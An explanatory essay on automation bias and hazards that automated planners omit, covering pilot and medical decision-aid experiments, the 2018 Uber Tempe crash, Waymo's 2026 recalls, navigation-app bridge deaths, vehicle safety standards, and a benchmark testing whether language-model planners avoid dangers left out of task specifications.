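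Several other pilots in his group also rejected the western route on a single criterion, saw no other plausible option and went back to the program's suggestion. They gave no sign of having considered whether the forecast for the storms beside the suggested route might be wrong. A plan will usually pass a check against the criteria used to produce it, and the program had selected the eastern route for having no forecast turbulence, so the turbulence check favored that route.

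Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as an explanation and call it a shallow label. If the pilots had simply trusted the computer, they would have had no reason to look for alternatives. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the weather in Case 3, compared with only five of the sketching pilots and three of the request group, a statistically significant difference.

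A sketching pilot also reached the poor eastern route without any suggestion. He chose one navigation point at a time to avoid the nearest bad weather, which led him between the two large storms. He never compared the eastern side as a whole with the western side. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

The objection to "overreliance" is convincing if the word means blind acceptance. One could still say that the pilots relied too much on the program, because they held their own western route to a higher standard than the program's eastern one. This more specific diagnosis calls for a different remedy. Telling these pilots to look for alternatives would have achieved little, since most had already found the better route.

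This explanation is limited by its reliance on what the pilots said, since a pilot might have thought about the storms growing without mentioning it. However, the final choices in Case 1 independently support the explanation, because most of the pilots who sketched left more room for error.

Layton and colleagues had predicted that suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they did not foresee that this would affect Case 1. They admit that, as designers, they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group.

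### Where the aid helped

In Case 2, a plane flying from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass a line of storms to the north, with tailwinds, or to the south, with headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with one in the request group and none in the automatic group. The southern routes took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind map. The program's calculations included winds, which protected pilots who forgot about them.

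Case 4 involved an isolated storm near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The program suggested going north of the storm, but the storm was drifting northeast. Going south took 3 minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Ten of the thirty pilots accepted the extra time and fuel to stay clear of the storm. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that the version of the program affected the pilots' choices, and they saw no objective way to say which pilots were right.

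The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten chose the program's route, or one on the same side of the weather.

| Case | Route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, close to the storms | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Efficient, north of the storms | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor, between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly quicker, north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

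Pilots in the automatic group accepted nearly all the suggestions in Cases 1 and 2, but fewer than half accepted the poor one in Case 3. They therefore caught some bad advice, but not enough for a designer to depend on their judgement. Making pilots do everything by hand would bring back the errors of Case 2. In Case 3, one sketching pilot went around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Smith and colleagues suggested, among other changes, that the program offer the best route on each side of a storm.

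The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and help revise the plans during flight. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) examined when the program's suggestions influenced dispatchers and whether the influence was beneficial or harmful. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) drew on both the dispatchers and the pilots, and concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's thinking can significantly affect how they assess the situation and compare solutions.

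The repeat with dispatchers extends the research to a second profession and nearly doubles the number of participants. But the dispatchers worked on the same four cases with the same program, and only one case contained a clearly poor suggestion, so the repeat cannot show how often an aid would do harm in other weather.

### When operators know that the model is wrong

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives some reason to doubt that a warning about the model is enough to restore an operator's judgement. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy asked 34 people, mostly graduate students, to plan walks across the Moon. Each participant drew a path on a map, and the program calculated its cost. The participant could then move, add or remove points to reduce that cost, with a penalty for taking longer than four minutes.

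The definition of cost varied by task. One task used travel time, which depended on distance and slope, and another used an "exploration" score, which combined the walker's energy use with the angle of the sunlight. After four tasks with accurate costs, participants repeated these two with a faulty cost model. The researchers told them about the fault and showed them examples of how far the program's figures differed from the real ones.

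When the model was accurate, only 2% of final paths were worse than the participant's first attempt. When it was faulty, 6 of the 34 participants (18%) made their path worse in the travel-time task, and 12 (35%) did so in the exploration task. Those paths worsened by an average of 17% in the travel-time task but only 3% in the exploration task.

The participants all knew about the fault, so the experiment did not test a hidden omission. In principle, they were better off than the pilots in Case 3, who received no warning about the suggested route. But they could not work out which changes would help just from knowing that the figures were wrong, and they still had to revise their paths using feedback from the faulty model. Many still improved their paths. In the travel-time task, the average improvement from the first path to the final one was 12% with the faulty model and 27% with the accurate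 one. The tasks with the faulty model always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

Cummings and colleagues mention another study in which experts planning ship routes took minutes on a simple problem that an algorithm solved in seconds. An operator who solves the problem again to check the answer therefore loses most of the time the aid saved. This is a serious difficulty in emergencies and military operations, where people most need fast aids and have the least time to check them. Cummings had discussed these settings in a 2004 review, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*.

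### How much to infer from silence

An operator who cannot check a plan may take some comfort from the absence of a warning. How much comfort is justified depends on the model's coverage, which is the share of real threats it includes.

Suppose that 10% of trips involve a serious threat. An aid never gives false alarms, and it detects 95% of the threats in its model, but 40% of threats are of kinds that the model leaves out. Over 1,000 trips, we would expect the following:

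- 100 trips involve a threat. In 60 of them it is a kind of threat that the model includes, and in 40 it is not.
- The aid gives a warning on 57 of those 60 trips and misses the other 3.
- It gives no warning on 943 trips, made up of 900 safe trips, the 3 it missed and the 40 with threats outside its model.

When the aid gives no warning, the chance of a threat is therefore 43/943, or about 4.6%. An operator who assumes that the model covers every threat would expect the aid to detect 95 of the 100 and miss 5, which gives a chance of 5/905, or about 0.55%. The actual chance is more than eight times as high.

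If p is the chance of a threat before the aid responds, c is coverage and d is the detection rate for modelled threats, the general formula is

P(threat | silence) = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

Better detection would hardly lower the chance that a threat is present when the aid gives no warning. If the aid found every threat in its model, that chance would fall only from 4.6% to 4.3%. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% while leaving detection at 95% would lower it to 2.6%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 95% detection rate, and a buyer could easily assume it applies to all threats.

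When the aid flags no threat, the risk still falls from 10% to 4.6%, so an operator would also be wrong to ignore that result altogether. But the right adjustment depends on the aid's coverage, which operators can rarely know.

A lack of warnings can be even weaker evidence of safety when the planner itself recommends the route. A planner discards routes that break its limits, so the one it displays will normally have no warnings. In Case 3, the eastern route showed no forecast turbulence or precipitation because the program had searched for a route with neither. Where avoiding an unmodelled threat takes extra time, as at the ford, the search favours routes that cross it. The 4.6% would then be too low, because it is based on the assumption that the recommended route is no more exposed to such threats than any other.

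### Experiments with missed warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with students in a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments, and some also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and alerted them when something needed attention. The computer missed some events that the instruments showed correctly. Students without the computer responded to 97% of these events, and students with it responded to only 59%.

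The students with the computer could see everything the other students could. They seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as a reason not to look, as an operator would who assumed the computer would flag every problem. These were students in a simulator, not airline pilots, but professionals have shown a similar effect.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty professional readers judged 60 sets of films with the software's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same films without them. Half of the sets contained a cancer. When the software had failed to mark the cancer, readers using it detected about 21% of cases, compared with about 46% for readers without it.

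The gap may be partly due to differences between the readers, since the follow-up study used different people. The films also included far more software failures than a clinic would normally see, so the result is a poor guide to how many cancers the software would cause a real clinic to miss. The extra failures don't explain, however, why the readers with the software did so badly on unmarked cancers.

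In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs in nine scenarios. The prescribing software sometimes gave correct alerts, sometimes gave incorrect ones or missed an error, and sometimes had no alerts. Each student worked both with and without alerts, so the study did not have to compare different people. In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3% compared with no alerts, but missed errors rose by 33.3% when the alert system failed. Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected the bias.

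Trials with current AI systems have mostly tested wrong advice rather than omissions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed training in the use of AI, so such training evidently does not fully protect doctors from wrong advice.

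Unlike a route on a map, a chatbot's diagnosis usually comes with reasons that a doctor can dispute. When a plan omits a hazard, there is no statement about it to dispute, so omissions may be harder to catch than wrong statements. The trial by Qazi and colleagues did not compare the two.

### Good advice that operators reject

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. An operator who learns that a route planner once missed a flooded ford may start to ignore its advice on low bridges, which it handles well.

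Experience may also affect whether people follow recommendations. *Leading the Convoy* asked 126 undergraduates and 29 members of military special operations units to choose a route for a convoy. A human source and an automated tool each recommended a different route, and a third route was recommended by neither. The soldiers were significantly more likely than the students to choose the third route. They also saw less risk in the situation and found the task less demanding. The soldiers were thus more willing to ignore both sources, but this does not establish that they chose better. They were also about twice as old as the students, on average, so military training may not be the only reason for the difference.

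Operators don't always accept what an aid displays, and removing the aid might not make them safer. In *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) gave 26 British family doctors prescribing advice that was deliberately wrong in some cases. The doctors made the right decision about 50% of the time before seeing the advice and 58% afterwards, but in about 5% of cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

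*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed effects of AI advice. In the experiment, 28 pathology specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases incorrect advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

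The figures from Lyell and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when an alert system does more good than harm. A correct alert reduces missed errors by 38.3%, and a missing one increases them by 33.3%. Ignoring false alerts, and assuming that people behave the same way however often the system fails, it reduces the total number of missed errors as long as it catches more than about 47% of them:

33.3 / (38.3 + 33.3) = 0.465

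The aid in the silence example catches 57% of threats, so by this estimate it would reduce missed threats overall by about 7.5%. But operators would do worse with the aid than without it on the 43% of threats it fails to catch, most of which its model omits. The aid would still look like a success when results are averaged over all trips.

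## Road accidents and recalls involving hazards the software did not handle

After a crash, investigators have to use recordings and company documents to work out which hazards the aid missed, whereas researchers running an experiment choose these beforehand. Driverless cars are well documented in both ways, because they log what their sensors detect and US rules require a company to file a public report when it recalls equipment over a safety defect.

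In such a car, perception software turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with labels such as "vehicle" or "bicyclist". Prediction software estimates where each object will go. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, which the car follows without human approval.

A hazard can therefore go unhandled because the model leaves it out, because the software fails to recognise it, or because the software recognises it but gives it too little weight. Each failure needs a different repair, so a better camera won't help a car that already detects water ahead but keeps driving.

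### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on an 11.2-mile test loop. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

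| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and labels her a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system also labels her an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and that the braking it is allowed to use cannot prevent it |
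| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, and the car travelled roughly 105 metres while tracking her. But the software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could detect an object there without predicting that the object would cross the lanes. The changing labels made this worse because each time the label changed, the software did not use her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily from left to right.

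Pedestrians crossing there were a known threat. The median she crossed from had four signs telling people to use the crosswalk, and a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway. In a 24-hour count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The accident record listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there in ten years. A safety team could have learned of the hazard by walking the route and seeing the signs, but not from accident statistics alone. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to handle this kind of crossing.

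Uber had programmed a one-second pause between detecting an emergency and responding to it, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The pause used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe, and left the braking to the operator.

A rough calculation shows what this rule cost. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), the car was about 21.5 metres from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second, which gives

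impact speed = √(17.9² − 2 × 7 × 21.5) ≈ 4.4 metres per second

The impact speed would have been about 10 mph instead of 39, assuming the brakes reached full force instantly. If they had taken effect after half a second, it would still have fallen to about 27 mph.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off while its own system was driving. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the car. The remaining operator, who could have intervened, was streaming a television show on her phone.

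The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is closely related to automation bias. Uber could have checked its in-car camera recordings for this, but rarely did. Its safety plan therefore had a gap much like the one in its software, because it relied on the operator always watching.

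After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's safety systems on during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The city replaced the brick path with rocks. In letters that December, the NTSB (2019) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to make developers submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary. It also asked Arizona to require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators.

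The software's main omission in Tempe was the possibility that a pedestrian would cross at that point. It also recognised the pedestrian poorly, and the rule against late braking removed the last chance to limit the harm. Better recognition alone might not have saved her, because the software would still have needed to allow for her crossing there.

### A flooded road in San Antonio, April 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began operating in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. On 20 April, during heavy rain, floodwater swept one of its empty cars into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had got stuck in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

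In its recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The road had a 40 mph limit, and Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

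The software seems to have recognised this hazard but given it too little weight. If the model had contained nothing about water, the software would not have slowed the car for it.

The word "potentially" leaves some doubt about what the software got wrong. It may have set the loss from a flood too low, like the planner that still recommended the ford when its model put the loss at 200 minutes instead of 1,000. It may have had the right loss but badly underestimated the chance that the water was dangerous. Or it may have treated slowing down as an adequate precaution in a current, as it would be in a puddle.

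Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, and its planner may not work by weighing averages. These explanations would require different corrections, so "too little weight" is more a description of the behaviour than an explanation of it.

Nobody was in the car to stop it. Waymo could have intervened earlier by keeping its cars off roads likely to flood. On the day of the incident, it did this for the whole fleet, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

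These restrictions were interim. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the filing on 6 May, and the regulator's acknowledgement (NHTSA, 2026) also describes the remedy as under development. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions did not keep the cars away from every flood.

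### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began in Phoenix, where one of its cars on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone without recognising the closure. Waymo describes these zones as "pre-planned" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so whoever scheduled the work knew about the closures in advance.

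Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

In the Phoenix incidents, the software failed to recognize closures. In San Francisco, some cars had that problem and others swerved into a closed lane to avoid something else. Waymo did not publish how many of the seven cars had each problem. Cars that swerve this way need different priorities in their software, but changing those priorities would not help a car that failed to recognize the closure.

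In at least one case, passengers could see the danger. Elliot Slade, who was travelling through San Francisco with his fiancée in May, told CBS News that the car sped up as it approached construction signs, flashing lights and police. Like the residents of Herisau who watched vans turn onto their hiking trail, he knew about the hazard but was not driving.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and this time Waymo issued a full software remedy. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made a car slow down when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

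Closed-lane incidents continued after the remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide.

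Waymo's June filing listed 13 incidents over 38 days, and the later recall listed 11 over 40 days. These counts can't be compared directly as rates because the fleet had grown by about 16%, the two recalls may count different things, and the rates also depend on Waymo's freeway mileage in each period. Still, a successful repair should have reduced incidents much more. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the later incidents.

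Changing a driving system's priorities is hard. An earlier Waymo recall involved cars that passed stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the remedy as a software update that stopped the system from prioritising moving on so as not to hold up other vehicles. The system had apparently ranked this above a child's safety. In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

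On the day it filed the new closed-lane recall, Waymo also filed one about police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Like the software in Tempe, this system seems to have made poor use of what it had just observed.

| Hazard | Vehicles | Main failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
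| Stopped school buses (2025) | About 3,000 | Too little weight | Complete by 17 November 2025; regulator now checking whether it failed |
| Flooded faster roads | 3,791 | Too little weight | Restrictions from 20 April 2026; final remedy in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Not recognised, too little weight, or both | Complete by 29 June 2026; similar incidents from October |
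| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Not yet clear | No freeway driving; no final remedy by 30 November 2026 |
| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Lost sight of the officer | Complete by 6 November 2026 |

This does not mean that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Rivers quotes the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes. Even if that figure is correct, a fleet can be safer on average and still handle one particular hazard worse than almost any driver would.

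### Drivers who followed the map

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drove off a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, that had collapsed nine years earlier, and drowned in the creek below. His family sued Google in September 2023, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across the bridge. According to the lawsuit, a local resident had reported the collapse through the app's "suggest an edit" feature in 2020, and Google replied by email that it was reviewing the suggestion. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge.

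A similar accident killed three men in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh in November 2024, when their car fell from an incomplete bridge. Again, nothing blocked the approach. Police said that floods had washed away part of the bridge and that the navigation app did not show this.

Both cases appear to be omissions, in which the map did not mark the road as closed. In Hickory, if the lawsuit is right, the company had received the information but had not added it to the map.

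The drivers had the authority and every reason to reject the route, but they had little chance of noticing that anything was wrong. At night, a driver sees only as far as the headlights reach, and a missing bridge deck is hard to distinguish from the surrounding darkness. The operator in Tempe had street lighting and a woman in plain view, but she was looking at her phone.

Relying on a human reviewer therefore assumes at least that the person is looking and that the hazard is visible in time to act. Telling drivers to pay attention addresses only the first assumption and would have done little for Paxson. Either a barrier across the road or a corrected map would have helped him.

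A navigation app usually relies on its map alone, whereas a driverless car also has sensors that can detect a hazard the map omits. The car in San Antonio did detect the water. A human driver might have turned back at that point, although people drive into floodwater too. With no driver, avoiding the hazard depends entirely on how the software responds once it is detected.

### What engineers should settle before release

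Engineers who build automated vehicles start by writing down the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. The engineering body SAE International calls these conditions the operational design domain. They can include areas, types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. Uber's system, for example, could drive itself only on routes the company had mapped beforehand.

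Waymo's domain in California is much larger, and the state has to approve it. Waymo wrote to the state's utilities commission that the Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an expansion in November 2025. The expansion added more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new type of vehicle.

In hazard analysis, engineers then consider how each thing the vehicle does, such as keeping to its lane, could cause harm in each situation within the domain. Engineers in the car industry commonly rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily somebody could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine how much protection the design needs.

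The third rating, controllability, deserves particular suspicion because it depends on what engineers assume about the driver. If Uber's engineers had assumed an alert operator, a pedestrian crossing at night would have seemed easy to control, but it is hardly controllable when the operator is watching television. Engineers of a driverless taxi can't count on a person in the driver's seat to reduce the risk from a flooded road.

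Older safety standards for vehicle electronics deal mainly with faults, such as a short circuit or a failed brake controller. In Tempe, investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash, and the Waymo car in the flood slowed down as programmed. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

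| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers know that the vehicle can cause harm here | Engineers have examined the scenario and the vehicle handles it |
| **Unknown** | The vehicle can cause harm here and nobody has noticed | The vehicle would cope, though nobody has examined the scenario |

Whether a condition is hazardous depends on the vehicle as well as the road. A flood is hazardous for a car that only slows down, but may not be for a later version that stops in time. A hazard is "known" if the engineers know about it, even if nothing in the software represents it.

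Developers have to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known scenarios, they can improve the sensors or software, or restrict where the vehicle drives, and then test whether the change worked. They search for unknown ones with simulation, road tests and varied combinations of conditions. Finding a hazardous scenario does not reduce its risk until developers address it.

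Waymo's freeway recalls show a weakness in how people may use this scheme. After May 2026, "freeway construction zone" was a known hazardous scenario. The June update was supposed to make it harmless, and Waymo presumably had test results suggesting that it had. But that name covers many situations, with different cones, signs, lighting, lane layouts and police vehicles. Engineers can test thirty versions and label the whole scenario "known, not hazardous" in the table when a thirty-first version, which nobody has examined, is still dangerous.

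UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes. The developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance or require a particular technology.

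A safety case would have helped in Tempe because Uber would have had to explain in writing why it was acceptable to test on that road with software that made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The real reason would have been that the operator would be watching, and a reviewer could then have asked for evidence that operators did watch. Recordings that could have answered that question already existed. A company that wants to launch can still write a persuasive safety case that is wrong, so the process also needs a reviewer independent enough to reject it.

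### Exclusions that the car can check

The quickest response to a known hazard is to exclude it from the operational design domain. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, long before it could have redesigned and tested the software. It also took its cars off freeways while it worked on the closed-lane problem. A written exclusion makes clear who is responsible, gives a regulator a limit to enforce, and can protect people from a failure that nobody yet understands.

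How well an exclusion works depends on whether the car can detect when it applies. A car can easily obey "do not drive on freeways" because it can use its map and position to check for freeways before choosing a route. "Do not drive in closed lanes" is much harder to obey because the car must recognise a closed lane, which the cars in Phoenix failed to do. Writing the rule in a document would not have helped them recognise one.

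A company can work around this problem by excluding conditions that the car can check and that usually accompany the hazard. Waymo's flood restrictions, for example, relied on weather and location. This approach rules out many safe trips and still allows some dangerous ones.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 trips in a rainy month would meet a dangerous flood. A car that recognises such water and stops 80% of the time still drives into 2 of the 10. A weather rule that cancels 100 of the trips, including 7 of the 10 dangerous ones, leaves 3 dangerous trips. Using both reduces the number to an average of 0.6, provided the floods that the weather rule misses are no harder for the car to recognise than the others. They may well be harder, because a weather rule misses water that has flowed into a dry neighbourhood from a storm upstream, and a car may also be less prepared for it there.

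Some hazards can't sensibly be excluded by restricting where a car drives. Uber could have avoided N. Mill Avenue, but people cross outside crosswalks on nearly every city street, so avoiding every street where they might do so would rule out city driving. The car was on its test route, inside Uber's permitted area, when it hit the woman. Uber's remaining options were to give the software a way to handle such crossings or to make sure that somebody in the car could.

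Conditions can also change during a trip. A car may set off on a dry road that is under water twenty minutes later, or reach a lane that a road crew has just closed. It then needs a run-time monitor to detect that it has left its domain, and a safe action to take next. Stopping is reasonable at the edge of a flood, but in the middle of a freeway construction zone it leaves a stationary car among workers and machinery. Waymo's June remedy had the car slow down when it might be in such a zone and gave remote staff more ability to help. For a planned closure, adding the road authority's schedule to the route planner before the car left would have been better still.

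## Language models as planners when the hazard is not written down

Waymo had to add floods, cones and closures to its software or its restrictions one at a time. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, might need fewer such additions. Its training text covers knives, toddlers, wet floors and metal in microwaves, so it could apply that knowledge even when a task's specification mentions none of those dangers. Roboticists already use such models as planners. The model writes a list of actions, and a lower-level controller carries them out.

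A child near the table doesn't affect a conventional planner's plan unless its model links children to an action's preconditions, effects or cost. A language model could infer the danger from the mention of a child, but it may not do so while working on another task. Researchers can test this by leaving the danger out of the specification and examining the model's plan.

### A knife, a child and a hidden rule

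*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. Each task has two versions. The language model receives the basic version, which lists the facts, the goal, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. Only the program that checks the plans receives the other version, which adds danger rules specifying when an action causes harm.

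In one task, a robot has to put down a knife, and the facts include a child near the table. Here are two plans, with the checker's running count of dangers.

| Step | Plan A | Dangers | Plan B | Dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to the table | 0 | Move to the table | 0 |
| 2 | Put the knife on the table | 1 | Open the drawer | 0 |
| 3 | | | Put the knife in the drawer | 0 |
| 4 | | | Close the drawer | 0 |

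Both plans achieve the goal. In plan A, the second action triggers the rule because the child can reach the knife. The same action would be harmless if there were no child near the table. DESPITE counts a plan as safe only if it reaches the goal with no dangers.

A planner that minimises the number of actions would choose plan A, because nothing in the basic version favours the drawer. The child is therefore an omitted threat even though the child is in the data, just as an axle limit was when the routing service assumed a truck weighed nothing.

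The checker always gives the same verdict on the same plan, which is an advantage over benchmarks that use another language model as the judge. But the verdict can still be wrong if the danger rule behind it is wrong. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, drafted the tasks and their danger rules from household-task datasets, hospital injury records and a database of social norms. People then reviewed every task that passed the automatic checks and rejected about a third. Some judgement calls surely remain, such as whether a drawer is a safe place for a dangerous object when children can open it.

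### Planning ability and safety awareness

Zhang and colleagues separate a model's ability to plan from its ability to avoid danger:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks for which the model writes a plan that works, whether or not it is safe.
- Safety (S) is the share for which the plan works and triggers no danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share for which the plan triggers no danger, whether or not it works.

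To measure safety intention, the checker repairs infeasible steps in a plan. Suppose a model's plan puts the knife in the drawer without first opening the drawer. The plan is infeasible, but the checker changes the state so that the drawer is open, continues, and finds no danger. The model gets credit for safety intention only.

The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. These are some of the results.

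| Model | Plans that work (F) | Plans that avoid danger (SI) | Working plans that are safe (S/F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 41.2% |
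| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plan was dangerous on 28.3%. (The paper's main text has 28.7%, which seems to include the failed plans.) Nearly one in five working plans from GPT-5, the safest model, triggered a danger.

Among the 18 open models, which anyone can download, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 in safety intention.

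Across all 23 models, the rate of safe completion is close to the product of the other two measures:

S ≈ F × SI

For GPT-5, the product is 0.995 × 0.814, or 81.0%, which matches the observed rate. On this account, larger open models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work.

The formula predicts less well than its excellent statistical fit suggests. By definition, S equals SI if every plan works and is zero if no plan works, whatever SI is, so the formula is always right in those two cases. In between, the product is often too high. It predicts 27.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, against an observed 21.6%, and 25.1% for Qwen3-Coder 480B, against 16.8%.

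One possible reason for the flat trend is that the safety intention measure overstates how often weak planners try to avoid danger. A plan too garbled to do anything also triggers no danger, which may partly explain how Llama 3.2 3B avoided danger on 41.4% of tasks when almost none of its plans worked. If so, larger models may have improved more than the trend implies. However, people inspected 50 plans and agreed every time with the automatic label for whether the model had tried to avoid the danger. This is reassuring, but 50 plans is a small sample for a measure so central to the argument.

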